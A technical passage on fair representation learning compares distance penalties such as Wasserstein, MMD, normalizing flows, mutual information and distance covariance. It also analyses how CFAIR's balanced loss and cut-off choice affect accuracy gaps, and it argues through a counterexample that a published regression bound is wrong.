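Here f can be any 1-Lipschitz function, meaning one that never changes faster than its input. In the example, the best choice is f(z) = |z − 5|. Its average is 3 for the women and 1 for the men, so the difference is again 2.

The distance remains useful when the groups barely overlap. The table compares three distances for two groups, where everyone within a group has the same value of Z.

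| Separation between the groups | Total variation | MMD² (γ = 0.1) | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.9999 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.836 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.190 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the encoder moves the groups from 10 apart to 9 apart, the total variation distance stays at 1, MMD² falls by 0.0005 and the Wasserstein distance falls by 1. Of the three, only the Wasserstein distance gives the encoder a clear direction at every separation. A near-perfect adversary, like MMD here, gives the encoder only tiny gradients.

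A small Wasserstein distance W, like a small MMD, does not ensure that similar shares of each group fall above a hard cut-off. If the men have Z values of 4 and 6 and the women 4.1 and 6.1, W is only 0.1, but a cut-off at 4.05 has half the men and all the women above it. However, if a predictor's score changes at most L times as fast as Z, the groups' average scores differ by at most L × W.

For a single score, the calculation only requires sorting. When Z is a long list of numbers, exact matching takes much more computation, and the estimate needs far more data. Its error shrinks roughly as n to the power −1/d, where n is the number of records and d > 2 is the length of Z. With d = 10, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many records. Designers often train a network to approximate f instead, but this means training against an opponent again.

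The conditional version solves one matching problem for each label. If a batch contains two high-earning women, it matches half of the high-earning men to each woman, so the result depends heavily on which two women are in the batch. Chi and colleagues adapted the Wasserstein distance to numerical labels, which a later section covers.

### Normalizing flows

The total variation distance would give the strongest guarantee, but calculating it requires the density of Z in each group. Normalizing flows, the invertible networks in Parikh and colleagues' comparison, make this possible. Each z comes from exactly one x, so

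density of Z at z = density of X at x × |dx/dz|

With several features, the last factor becomes the absolute determinant of the matrix of derivatives.

Suppose X is a test score that is normally distributed in each group, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in group 0, and a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5 in group 1. One flow turns x into (x − 50) / 10 for group 0, and another turns it into (x − 40) / 5 for group 1. In group 0, the density at x = 50 is 0.0399 and one unit of Z covers 10 points, so the density of Z at 0 is 0.0399 × 10 = 0.399. In group 1, the density at x = 40 is 0.0798 and one unit of Z covers 5 points, so the density of Z at 0 is also 0.399. The two densities agree at every other z too, so the distance between the two distributions of Z is zero.

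When the densities differ, the designer can estimate the total variation distance by averaging max(0, 1 − density in group 1 / density in group 0) over values of Z drawn from group 0. This distance is an upper bound on the gap of every later predictor.

Fair Normalizing Flows, a method from Balunović and colleagues, uses this idea. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* treats the method as the state of the art. The exactness depends on the density of X used in the formula. The designer has to estimate that density, and any error in the estimate carries over to the guarantee.

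The method also trains a separate flow for each group, so it needs a person's group to make a prediction. In the example, a score of 45 becomes −0.5 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. Z must have as many numbers as X, and the network can use only layers whose determinant is easy to calculate.

Conditional alignment is harder for flows than marginal alignment. The true label of a new person is unknown, so a single flow per group must align the low earners and the high earners at once. An invertible encoder also loses no information, so within each group Z separates high earners from low earners exactly as well as X did. Exact conditional alignment requires this separation to be equal across groups, so no invertible encoder can achieve it if the features separate the labels better for women than for men. An ordinary encoder could, by discarding some information about women. Even before alignment,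 the designer has to estimate a density over all the features for each combination of group and label, which is difficult when the data contain only a few high-earning women.

### Mutual information

The mutual information between Z and the group, I(Z; A), is how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about the group. It equals the reference loss of a cross-entropy adversary minus the loss of the best possible adversary. In the earlier example with a 95% majority, it was 0.199 − 0.167 = 0.032.

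Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, proved that this quantity limits the demographic parity gap of every decision based on Z. A simple version of the bound takes a few steps. Let π be group 1's share of the population and Δ the demographic parity gap. The positive rate in group 1 differs from the overall rate by (1 − π)Δ, and the rate in group 0 differs from it by πΔ. The information that the decision carries about the group is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, between each group's decisions and the overall decisions. Pinsker's inequality says that each divergence is at least twice the squared difference in rates. The average is therefore at least

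2π(1 − π)²Δ² + 2(1 − π)π²Δ² = 2π(1 − π)Δ²

A decision based on Z can't carry more information about the group than Z does, so

demographic parity gap ≤ √( I(Z; A) / (2π(1 − π)) )

For the 95% example, the bound is 0.58 and the true gap is 0.368. On Adult, where women are 32.7% of the population, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 requires the information to be below 0.0011, which is a very strict target.

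Calculating I(Z; A) directly would require the density of Z in each group, so Gupta and colleagues split it in two:

I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | A)

The first term is everything Z reveals about the features, and the second is what it reveals beyond the group. The method replaces the first term with an upper bound, which can be calculated with a standard formula when the encoder outputs a normal distribution. It replaces the second with a lower bound from a contrastive task, in which a scoring function has to pick out a person's own Z from M candidates in the same group. Since the method subtracts a lower bound from an upper bound, the result can't be smaller than the true information.

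When the person's own Z is among the M candidates, the contrastive estimate can't exceed ln M, which is 4.2 nats for 64 candidates and 0.7 for two. If Z holds more information about the features than that limit, the estimate of I(Z; A) is too high, and the penalty makes the encoder discard information unrelated to the group.

Gupta and colleagues doubled the weight of the second term because this worked better in practice. The quantity they minimise is therefore no longer an upper bound on I(Z; A), and a designer who wants that guarantee has to recalculate the bound afterwards with equal weights.

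For conditional alignment, the same inequality holds among people with the same label and limits the gap in FPR or FNR. The candidates must then share both the group and the label. Only 15% of Adult's high earners are women, so guaranteeing an FNR gap of at most 0.05 requires the information to be below 0.0006.

### The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence

Kernel methods have continued to develop. The *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, from December 2025, uses the same three averages as MMD but takes their logarithms:

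ln(mean k within group 0) + ln(mean k within group 1) − 2 ln(mean k between groups)

For the four low earners with values 4, 6, 2 and 8, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is 0.81 at γ = 0.1. MMD measures the straight-line distance between two averages in the kernel's space, while this divergence measures the angle between them. Its gradient also stays strong when the groups are far apart. For the two groups in the Wasserstein table, the divergence is 20 at a separation of 10 and 5 at a separation of 5. However, because of the logarithm, a single distant record in a small cell can dominate the penalty.

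The theoretical case for the method is weaker than its inventors suggest. They prove that, for normal distributions, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is never larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and call it a tighter bound. But a smaller divergence doesn't mean better control, because this result shows that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence ensures a small Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, not the reverse.

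They tested it as a penalty on the predictions instead of on Z. The table shows averages over ten splits of Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute. All gaps are in percentage points.

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Demographic parity gap | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Difference in average prediction | 82.4 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| MMD | 81.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
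| Distance covariance | 82.3 | 4.8 | 12.4 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The other penalties reduced the demographic parity gap but widened the gap in true positive rates, as marginal alignment often does. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty also aligns marginal distributions, but it seems to have reduced both gaps.

But the table leaves out false positives. The bound from the section on choosing distributions implies that a model with equal error rates and a demographic parity gap of 0.024 would be wrong for at least 21.6% of people. This model was wrong for only 16.7%. Since its true positive rates were nearly equal, its false positive rate must have been at least five percentage points higher for women, given Adult's base rates.

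The inventors list accuracy parity among the fairness criteria, but their comparisons report only overall accuracy. The published figures are compatible with equal accuracy for men and women, and also with a gap of about seven points.

The small gap in true positive rates may also depend on the cut-off. The average score of true high earners still differed by 15 points between men and women, so the gap in true positive rates must be at least 15 points at some cut-off.

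A conditional version would compare the scores of men and women separately within each label, with the same amount of computation. The original experiments used batches of 1,024 on Adult, enough to include about 38 high-earning women, but batches of only 32 on COMPAS.

### Distance covariance

Distance covariance is zero only when two variables are independent. For two groups with shares p and q, it reduces to

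2p²q² × (2 × mean distance between groups − mean distance within group 0 − mean distance within group 1)

In the example with 4 and 6 against 2 and 8, the means are 3, 1 and 3, so the bracket is 2 and the result is 0.25. Like the Gaussian kernel, this measure detects the difference in spread, but it has no γ to choose. The general formula also covers numerical attributes such as age.

Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, used it for marginal alignment, rewarding dependence between Z and the label and penalising dependence between Z and the group. They tested it by predicting people's occupations from about 393,000 online biographies. The gap in true positive rates between men and women, combined over 28 occupations, fell from 16.3 to 12.7 points, while accuracy fell from 81.1% to 80.4%. An ensemble of adversaries reduced the gap to 6.1 points but cut accuracy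 to 60.2%. Zhou, Ip and Huang left the conditional version for later work.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built that version in *Deep Fair Learning*. They calculate the distance covariance within each label and weight each label by the number of ways to choose four records from it, so a label needs at least four records in the batch. This weighting strongly favours common labels. On Adult, high earners are a quarter of the population but receive about 1% of the weight, so the penalty barely aligns the people on whom FNR is measured. They acknowledge that their guarantee is weak for rare labels.

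They compared the method with versions of the adversarial methods of Zhao and colleagues and of Madras and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by the error-rate gap and its standard deviation in percentage points. For two labels, the error-rate gap is the root mean square of the differences in FPR and FNR.

| Task | No correction | Distance covariance | Zhao and colleagues | Madras and colleagues |
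|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 77.7; 3.6 | 79.2; 3.4 (0.2) | 77.7; 3.5 (1.0) | 77.3; 3.4 (1.6) |
| Occupation from biographies | 79.8; 15.6 | 77.9; 9.0 (0.6) | 78.4; 8.9 (1.1) | 78.8; 12.4 (0.2) |
| Sentiment of tweets | 71.2; 39.0 | 74.6; 10.5 (0.5) | 75.0; 11.9 (2.3) | 73.4; 12.8 (4.5) |

Distance covariance did about as well as the better adversary on each task and usually varied less between runs. The Adult result is weak evidence about alignment, because the uncorrected model, a logistic regression, already had a small gap and was barely more accurate than always answering "no". These figures also don't determine the accuracy gap. On Adult, a model with 79.2% accuracy whose false positive and false negative rates were each exactly equal across groups could have an accuracy gap anywhere from zero to about 17 points, depending on how its errors divide between the two types.

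The gains mostly remained when the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on Z. The gap rose only from 10.5 to 10.9 points on the tweets, and from 3.5 to 5.5 when detecting wavy hair in photographs of celebrities. They also proved a bound on the difference in average scores for later predictors, but it applies only to sufficiently smooth predictors and, for a given distance covariance, loosens as the groups become less equal in size.

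### Matching characteristic functions

*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* describes a penalty that does not compare pairs. It uses the characteristic function, which gives the average of exp(itZ) for each frequency t and completely determines a distribution. The method draws random frequencies and compares each group's characteristic function with that of a standard normal distribution, exp(−t²/2). It averages the squared differences over the frequencies and sums the results across groups. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the batch size, and each extra group adds one term.

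Comparing characteristic functions at only a few frequencies can miss a difference between two distributions. If one group has the values −1 and 1 with equal probability and the other has −3 and 3 with equal probability, their characteristic functions are cos(t) and cos(3t). These are 0.54 and −0.99 at t = 1, but both are −1 at t = π.

The conditional version needs a different target for each label. Matching low and high earners to the same normal distribution would remove the label from Z along with the group, so the designer could centre one target at −2 and the other at 2. The estimate for a cell with two people is as noisy here as with MMD.

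The method also has a simpler form for classification, which makes the groups' averages of Z equal, as matching with the linear kernel does. A logistic regression then can't use Z to predict the group. In the example with averages of 5, a logistic regression can't tell men from women, but one that predicts income with a cut-off of 7 still has unequal false positive rates.

### The methods compared

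| Method | Stability | Batch size | More than two groups | What a small value guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Can oscillate or collapse | Small batches work if every cell has members | One classifier with more outputs | Nothing against a stronger adversary |
| MMD | No opponent, but sensitive to γ | Large for rare cells; cost grows with the square | One term per group | Similar average scores for smooth predictors |
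| Wasserstein | Useful gradients at any separation | Very large if Z is long | One matching per pair of groups | Similar average scores for smooth predictors |
| Normalizing flows | No opponent, but restricted networks | Density estimates need many records per group | One flow per group | Similar rates for every predictor, if the densities are right |
| Mutual information | Sensitive to the weights of its two terms | Many candidates per group | One formula for all groups | Similar rates for every predictor, if the bound uses equal weights |
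| Cauchy–Schwarz | Strong gradients far apart, but sensitive to outliers | 1,024 on Adult; cost grows with the square | One term per group | No limit on gaps at hard cut-offs |
| Distance covariance | Usually steadier than adversaries in tests | 128 to 256 in tests; at least four records per label | One formula, including numerical attributes | Similar average scores for smooth predictors |
| Characteristic functions | No opponent, but depends on the frequencies drawn | Large for rare cells; cost grows in proportion | One term per group | No limit on gaps at hard cut-offs |

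## Balancing false positives and false negatives

When an adversary or a distance penalty successfully aligns the conditional distributions, men and women have the same FPR and the same FNR. The remaining accuracy gap is the base-rate gap times the difference between FNR and FPR, so equal accuracy also requires shrinking that difference. One way is to make both rates small. If neither exceeds 0.05, an aligned model for Adult can't have an accuracy gap above 0.01. Few real tasks allow such accurate predictions, so in practice the designer has to trade one kind of error for the other until the two rates are close.

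### The CFAIR objective

Zhao and colleagues built this trade into the training. Their method, CFAIR (for conditional fair representations), has an encoder, a predictor and one adversary for each true label. The encoder and the predictor minimise

BER(predictor, on Y) − λ × [BER(adversary for Y = 0, on A) + BER(adversary for Y = 1, on A)]

while each adversary minimises its own BER. BER is the balanced error rate, which in their paper means the sum of FPR and FNR. For an adversary, it is the share of group 0 mistaken for group 1 plus the share of group 1 mistaken for group 0. Under exact alignment it equals 1, however unequal the groups are in size.

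Earlier adversarial methods typically used the ordinary average error for predicting both the label and the group. Using the balanced error rate instead stops the larger group from dominating the adversaries' objective. It also gives the rare label as much influence as the common one in the predictor's objective, which is the change that matters for accuracy parity.

Error counts give no gradient and minimising them is NP-hard, so Zhao and colleagues train the network on cross-entropy instead. The error rate within a class is the share of the population that is in that class and misclassified, divided by the class's share of the population. Cross-entropy in base 2 is at least 1 for every wrong answer, so it is an upper bound on the error count. Replacing the error count with this bound gives ordinary cross-entropy, with each record weighted by one divided by its class's share of the population.

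On Adult, 24.6% of people are high earners, so a high earner has a weight of 1 / 0.246 = 4.07 in the predictor's loss and a low earner has 1 / 0.754 = 1.33. Missing a high earner therefore adds about three times as much to the loss as wrongly flagging a low earner. The adversaries weight men and women by the same rule. Women make up 15% of the high earners and 38% of the low earners, so a woman counts 5.6 times as much as a man for the high-earner adversary and 1.6 times as much for the low-earner adversary. On COMPAS, where 46.7% of the labels are positive, a positive record counts only 1.14 times as much as a negative one in the predictor's loss.

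### How class weights move the cut-off

Suppose that, among people with a certain value of Z, a share s are truly positive. A predictor trained with ordinary cross-entropy learns to output s, and it gives a positive answer when s is above 0.5. With a weight w1 on positives and w0 on negatives, the output that minimises the loss is instead

w1 × s / (w1 × s + w0 × (1 − s))

This is above 0.5 when w1 × s is greater than w0 × (1 − s). If the weights are the inverse class shares and π is the overall share of positives, the condition becomes

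s / (1 − s) > π / (1 − π)

which means s > π. The balanced loss therefore lowers the effective cut-off from 0.5 to the overall base rate, 0.246 on Adult. Someone with a 30% chance of a high income gets a score of 57% and a positive answer.

In a hypothetical population, two groups of equal size have base rates of 35% and 15%, so 25% of all people are positive. The encoder gives each person one of four codes. Among people with the same label, the codes have exactly the same distribution in both groups.

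| Code | Positives (of 250) | Negatives (of 750) | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 77% |
| B | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| C | 50 | 210 | 19% |
| D | 20 | 420 | 5% |

With the ordinary loss, the predictor gives a positive prediction only for code A. The balanced loss weights positives three times as heavily, which lowers the cut-off to a 25% probability of being positive and adds code B. To make FPR and FNR exactly equal, the predictor must also give a positive prediction for a randomly chosen quarter of the people with code C.

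| Positive answers | FPR | FNR | Error, group 0 | Error, group 1 | Accuracy gap | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary loss) | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.236 | 0.124 | 0.112 | 0.180 |
| A and B (balanced loss) | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.202 | 0.178 | 0.024 | 0.190 |
| A, B and a quarter of C | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0 | 0.230 |

The balanced loss removed most of the gap and lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point. Group 0, which has more positives, became better off and group 1 became worse off. Removing the last 2.4 points of the gap made both groups worse off, which is hard to defend unless equality is valuable in itself.

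The balanced loss also did not make FPR equal to FNR. It minimises the sum of the two rates, and they are equal at the minimum only in special cases, such as when the scores of positives and negatives have mirror-image distributions. In this example, a weight of 3 on positives leaves FNR 12 points above FPR, and the two possible predictions for code C have the same weighted loss only at a weight of 4.2. A designer who wants a small accuracy gap should therefore start from the inverse class shares and adjust the weight on validation data.

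The same arithmetic explains why the balanced loss is expensive when positives are rare. Under exact alignment, the groups' errors add up to

(p0 + p1) × FNR + (2 − p0 − p1) × FPR

where p0 and p1 are the base rates. On Adult the two multipliers are 0.423 and 1.577. The balanced loss treats a ten-point fall in FNR as worth a ten-point rise in FPR, but that exchange raises the sum of the groups' errors by 0.115. Zhao and colleagues do prove that, under equalized odds, the sum of the errors is at most twice FPR + FNR. The guarantee is weak, though, since each group's error is an average of FPR and FNR and so can never exceed the larger of them.

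### The ablation on Adult and COMPAS

Zhao and colleagues compared five methods that share the same basic network and differ in their losses.

| Method | Loss on the label | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Ordinary | None |
| Marginal alignment (Edwards and Storkey) | Ordinary | One, sees only Z |
| Madras and colleagues | Ordinary | One, conditional on the label, absolute error |
| CFAIR-EO | Ordinary | Two, one per label, balanced cross-entropy |
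| CFAIR | Balanced | Two, one per label, balanced cross-entropy |

For Adult, the network had one hidden layer of 60 units, which served as Z, and each adversary had a hidden layer of 50 units. They trained for 100 passes in batches of 512, each with about 19 high-earning women on average, at adversary weights of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. For COMPAS, Z had only 10 numbers and the weights were 0.1, 1 and 10. (The paper's appendix gives the COMPAS adversaries an input of 60 numbers, which must be a slip.)

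On the Adult dataset, CFAIR, CFAIR-EO and the method of Madras and colleagues all made the equalized-odds gap small, and CFAIR-EO made it smaller than Madras and colleagues' method did. Zhao and colleagues credit both the separate adversaries and the cross-entropy loss, but the two methods differ in both respects, so we can't tell from this experiment which mattered.

Every method except CFAIR, including the network with no correction, kept an accuracy gap of around 0.12 between men and women. CFAIR's gap fell almost to zero at an adversary weight of 1,000, but its joint error, the sum of the errors for men and women, was higher. Zhao and colleagues accept that the balanced loss can hurt accuracy "to a large extent" on a dataset with so few positives.

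The aligned models' error rates differ by 0.12 between men and women, and the base rates differ by 0.196. If equalized odds had held exactly, FNR and FPR would have differed by 0.61. For instance, a model with an FPR of 0.04 and an FNR of 0.65 would have an error of 0.229 for men and 0.109 for women, and it would miss 65% of the high earners of each sex. With an equalized-odds gap of 0.05, FNR and FPR would still have to differ by at least 0.36.

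Alignment alone did not reduce the accuracy gap between men and women on Adult. It removed the differences in their error rates, but the part of the gap due to base rates must have grown to offset this. A likely reason is that the ordinary loss gives high earners only a quarter of the total weight, while the adversaries' penalty gives them half. The encoder can then most easily reduce the penalty for high earners by discarding the information that identifies them, which raises the FNR for both sexes.

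The comparison between CFAIR and CFAIR-EO isolates the effect of the balanced loss and is the strongest evidence that this loss, rather than the alignment, closed the gap. The experiments don't include a network with the balanced loss and no adversaries, so they can't show how much of CFAIR's result depended on alignment.

The adversary weight of 1,000 is a further reason for caution, because the adversaries' term dwarfs the prediction loss and Z may hold little except noise. A predictor trained with the balanced loss then outputs scores close to 50% for everyone. If noise puts half of the people above 50% and half below, the model is no better than a coin flip, but its accuracy gap is zero. Only the joint error distinguishes this model from a successful one. It is 1.0 for a coin flip and 0.36 for a model with an FPR and an FNR of 0.18. In the training curves on Adult, a collapsed model has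 a balanced cross-entropy, averaged over the two classes, of 0.693, compared with 0.558 under an ordinary loss.

On COMPAS, CFAIR reduced the accuracy gap, the equalized-odds gap and the demographic parity gap. All the fair methods lost accuracy as the adversary's weight rose, and CFAIR lost the least. CFAIR-EO did almost as well on every measure. This is expected, because the class weights move the cut-off only from 0.5 to 0.467, which makes the two methods nearly the same on this dataset. The differences between them are also hard to tell from chance. The test set has 1,852 people, about 925 in each group, so the margin of error on an accuracy gap is roughly four percentage points.

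### Moving one common cut-off

A designer can balance the errors of a conditionally aligned model without retraining it. Because Z is aligned, the groups have equal error rates at every cut-off on the predictor's score. As the cut-off rises from 0 to 1, FPR falls from 1 to 0 and FNR rises from 0 to 1, so the two rates cross. The designer can find the crossing point using held-out labelled data pooled from both groups. Where many people share the same score, as with code C above, making the two rates exactly equal requires randomizing some predictions.

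At that crossing point, the accuracy gap can't exceed the equalized-odds gap, whatever the base rates. To see this, let e be the common value of the pooled FPR and FNR. Each group's FPR differs from e by a share of the difference between the groups' FPRs, and likewise for FNR. Let a be group 0's share of all negatives and b its share of all positives. The accuracy gap is then at most

equalized-odds gap × [1 − (p0 − p1) × (b − a)]

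The group with the higher base rate always has the larger share of the positives, so the factor in brackets is never above 1. On Adult it is 0.95. At other cut-offs, the bound has the extra term for the difference between FNR and FPR, and this term kept the gap at 0.12 in the ablation.

For a fixed representation and a flexible predictor, weighting positives w times as heavily as negatives leads to the same decisions as applying a cut-off of 1 / (1 + w) to the score from unweighted training. Moving the cut-off keeps the score readable as a probability, whereas the weighted loss turned a 30% chance into a score of 57%. The designer can also reset the cut-off in minutes when new labelled data arrive. Weighting during training can still be worthwhile because it affects what the encoder learns. If the encoder has discarded the features that identify high earners, moving the cut-off cannot recover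 them.

A common cut-off can equalize accuracy without alignment. If a model answers "no" to everyone, each group's error rate equals its base rate, and on Adult the error for men is 0.197 higher than for women. If it answers "yes" to everyone, the error for women is 0.197 higher. When few people share the same score, the difference changes in tiny steps as the cut-off moves between these extremes, so it has to pass through zero somewhere. Almost any model therefore has a common cut-off at which it is equally accurate for both groups. But the groups may have very different FPRs and FNRs there whose effects on accuracy happen to cancel, as at the invented bank, and a change in base rates can make accuracy unequal again. Alignment provides equal accuracy together with equal rates of each kind of error.

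The ablation also doesn't compare CFAIR with an uncorrected network whose cut-off has been moved. Such a network might have matched CFAIR's accuracy gap on Adult at a lower joint error, though its equalized-odds gap would probably have been larger.

### Penalising the accuracy gap directly

Some designers care about accuracy parity but not about equalized odds. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2024), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, studied one such case, a model that detects which demographic groups a social media post is about. Mistaking a post about Latinx people for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse, so they saw no reason to treat false positives and false negatives differently. Their loss is

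overall error + λ × (cross-entropy for group 1 − cross-entropy for group 0)²

and with more than two groups they add one squared difference for every pair. Nothing has to be aligned and there is no adversary.

Their implementation weights positives and negatives inversely to their frequency within each group, so the penalty compares the groups' balanced accuracies rather than their standard accuracies. A model with an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.30 in both groups incurs no balanced-accuracy penalty, but it has an accuracy gap of 0.039 on Adult. They note that without the weights, the loss corresponds to standard accuracy. Even then, two groups can have the same cross-entropy but different error rates, so the designer still has to measure the accuracy gap.

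Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease also report that no model can satisfy both accuracy parity and equalized odds under realistic conditions such as unequal base rates. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model can satisfy both. These conclusions are compatible because a model can satisfy both criteria when its false positive rate equals its false negative rate. Most models trained in the ordinary way don't meet that condition, but a designer can meet it by changing the model's cut-off.

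### Later comparisons of CFAIR

Several research groups have since tested CFAIR or its variant, but on measures other than the accuracy gap. Xu and colleagues ran it five times at each adversary weight between 0.1 and 20 on Adult, COMPAS and the Dutch census, and called its overall performance "not satisfactory". On Adult, its curve of accuracy against fairness fell outside the chart's range. They point to the balanced loss and Adult's skewed labels as context, and the explanation fits, since a method that deliberately accepts more false positives will score poorly on plain accuracy. They also tested weights only up to 20, far below the 1,000 at which CFAIR had closed the accuracy gap.

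In *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations*, Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues (2025) compared CFAIR with a loss of their own, which rewards high balanced accuracy and penalises differences in it between groups. Their main measure, adjusted parity, reduces for two groups to

(2 × average balanced accuracy − 1) × (1 − difference in balanced accuracy)

On COMPAS, CFAIR was the best of the older methods on this measure and on equalized odds, although the new loss scored 45.9% higher on adjusted parity. On Adult, marginal alignment had the smallest equalized-odds gap of the older methods, contrary to the usual ranking. These results fit Zhao and colleagues' own view that CFAIR suits data with balanced labels.

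Adjusted parity doesn't detect the problem that the balanced loss solves, because equalized odds makes balanced accuracy equal in both groups whatever their base rates. Adjusted parity therefore doesn't penalize the cautious aligned model for Adult, despite the model's accuracy gap of 0.077.

In *MEDFAIR* (2022), Zong, Yang and Hospedales trained more than 7,000 models to compare eleven methods, including CFAIR, on ten medical imaging datasets. No method beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin, either on data like the training data or on data from other hospitals and scanners. The main measure was the AUROC in each group, which depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on the cut-off for a positive prediction. The benchmark therefore tests whether CFAIR produces better representations, but not whether it balances false positives and false negatives.

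Shi and colleagues tested CFAIR-EO, the variant without the balanced loss on the label. It was 76.2% accurate at predicting the label "attractive" in photographs of celebrities, with black hair as the sensitive attribute, while the uncorrected model was 78.3% accurate. They report gaps in true positive rates and score distributions, which don't determine the accuracy gap.

The case that CFAIR equalizes accuracy across groups therefore still depends on the original experiments on two datasets. Later results mostly concern its drawbacks, which are large when positives are rare and small when the labels are balanced.

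Sahyouni and colleagues trained their own method with balanced and with ordinary accuracies and found no significant difference. With the same settings, for example, adjusted parity on Adult was 0.632 and 0.635. But they evaluated every method by training a new random forest on Z that balanced the classes itself, so the original predictor's cut-off was discarded. Every later predictor of the same label trained on an aligned Z satisfies equalized odds, but it doesn't inherit the original predictor's balance between FPR and FNR. If a sales team trains an ordinary classifier on a representation from CFAIR, the classifier will have the same FPR and the same FNR for men and women, but it may still have a large accuracy gap unless the team also balances the loss or moves the cut-off.

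## Equal accuracy when the prediction is a number

Chi and colleagues studied conditional alignment for models that predict a number, such as a patient's healthcare spending. The accuracy gap is the difference in mean squared error between groups, and there is no cut-off to adjust. They let the model use the sensitive attribute during training but not when it makes predictions.

### Almost no two people share a label

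Conditional alignment requires people with the same true label, but when the label is spending in dollars, almost everyone has a different one. The distance covariance penalty of Shi and colleagues needs at least four records with the same label in a batch, so it would usually have nothing to compare in spending data. Using a separate adversary for each label would require almost as many adversaries as people.

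A designer could sort the labels into bands and, for example, treat everyone who spends between $6,000 and $10,000 as having the same label. But if most members of group 0 in this band spend about $6,000 and most members of group 1 spend about $10,000, aligning Z within the band would hide a real difference of about $4,000. Aligning within a band is marginal alignment on a small scale. Narrower bands reduce this problem but leave fewer people in each.

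Chi and colleagues avoid dividing the label into bands by giving a single network both Z and the label. The network's output changes gradually with the label, so data from people with similar labels helps to reveal group differences at each label value.

### A lower bound on the combined error

They first prove a counterpart to Zhao and Gordon's lower bound, using Wasserstein distances between the groups:

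Err0 + Err1 ≥ ½ × (distance between labels − distance between predictions)²

The bound applies when the first distance is the larger one, and is zero otherwise. To prove it, match each person's label with the prediction for that person. This is one way of turning a group's labels into its predictions, so the distance between the two is at most the average absolute error, which is at most √Err. A route from group 0's labels to group 1's labels through both sets of predictions then gives

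distance between labels ≤ √Err0 + distance between predictions + √Err1

The two square roots add up to at most √(2 × (Err0 + Err1)), and rearranging gives the bound.

Suppose average spending is $6,000 in group 0 and $10,000 in group 1, with the same spread. In thousands of dollars, the distance between the label distributions is 4. If the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, the two groups' mean squared errors must add up to at least ½ × 4² = 8. A model that is always $2,000 too high for group 0 and $2,000 too low for group 1 reaches this minimum, with an error of 4 in each group. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) proves similar bounds for demographic parity under other measures of error and gives an example that attains the minimum.

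As with yes-or-no predictions, conditional alignment lets this lower bound fall to zero.

### The published upper bound is wrong

The main theorem of Chi and colleagues, Theorem 3.2, is an upper bound on the accuracy gap. If no label or prediction is larger than M in absolute value, it states that

accuracy gap ≤ 8M² × (total variation distance between labels) + 3M × D

Here D is the absolute difference between the groups' average predictions at each label, averaged over one group's labels. The theorem uses the group that gives the smaller average. If the theorem were true, two groups with the same distribution of labels would have equal accuracy whenever their average predictions agreed at every label.

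An example contradicts this. Suppose everyone's true label is 0. The model predicts 0 for everyone in group 0, and M or −M with equal probability for each member of group 1. The label distributions are identical and the average prediction is 0 in both groups, so the bound is zero. But the mean squared error is 0 in group 0 and M² in group 1.

The mistake is in the appendix. The proof expands the squared error into Ŷ² − 2YŶ + Y² and bounds the terms separately. The middle term is handled correctly, because 2Y is fixed at any given label and only the average prediction matters. For the Ŷ² term, the proof replaces one factor of Ŷ with its maximum, M, and so turns a difference in average Ŷ² into M times a difference in average Ŷ. That step would be valid for an average of non-negative numbers over one distribution, but here the integral is over the difference between two distributions, which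 is positive for some predictions and negative for others. In the example, the average of Ŷ² differs by M² between the groups, while M times the difference in average predictions is 0.

The conference poster by Chi and colleagues repeats the bound unchanged, and no corrected version seems to have appeared.

### A bound that holds

The split for yes-or-no predictions has a counterpart here. Let e0(y) and e1(y) be the groups' mean squared errors among people with label y, and suppose that every label occurs in both groups. Then Err0 − Err1 is the sum of two parts:

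- the average of e0(y) − e1(y) over group 1's labels
- the average of e0 over group 0's labels, minus the average of e0 over group 1's labels

Exact conditional alignment gives both groups the same distribution of predictions at every label, so e0 and e1 are equal and the first part is zero. Each e(y) is the squared distance between the average prediction and y, plus the variance of the predictions. If only the averages match, as suggested by Theorem 3.2, the variances can still differ, as they do in the example above.

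For the second part, a prediction and a label can be at most 2M apart, so e(y) lies between 0 and 4M². The averages of such a quantity under two distributions differ by at most 4M² times their total variation distance. With exact conditional alignment, therefore,

accuracy gap ≤ 4M² × (total variation distance between labels)

The gap is zero if e(y) is the same at every label. More generally, the difference between the largest and smallest values of e(y) can replace 4M² in the bound. With only two labels, the bound is then exact, and the gap equals the difference in base rates times the difference in error between positives and negatives.

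Chi and colleagues conclude from their bounds that an accuracy gap arises "inevitably" when the groups' label distributions differ. But an upper bound only limits how large a gap can be, and a perfect predictor has no gap however much those distributions differ.

### Why the error varies with the label

A model trained to minimise squared error pulls its predictions towards the average because its information is imperfect. People with unusual labels get larger errors, so predictions are less accurate for a group with many such people, even if Z is exactly aligned.

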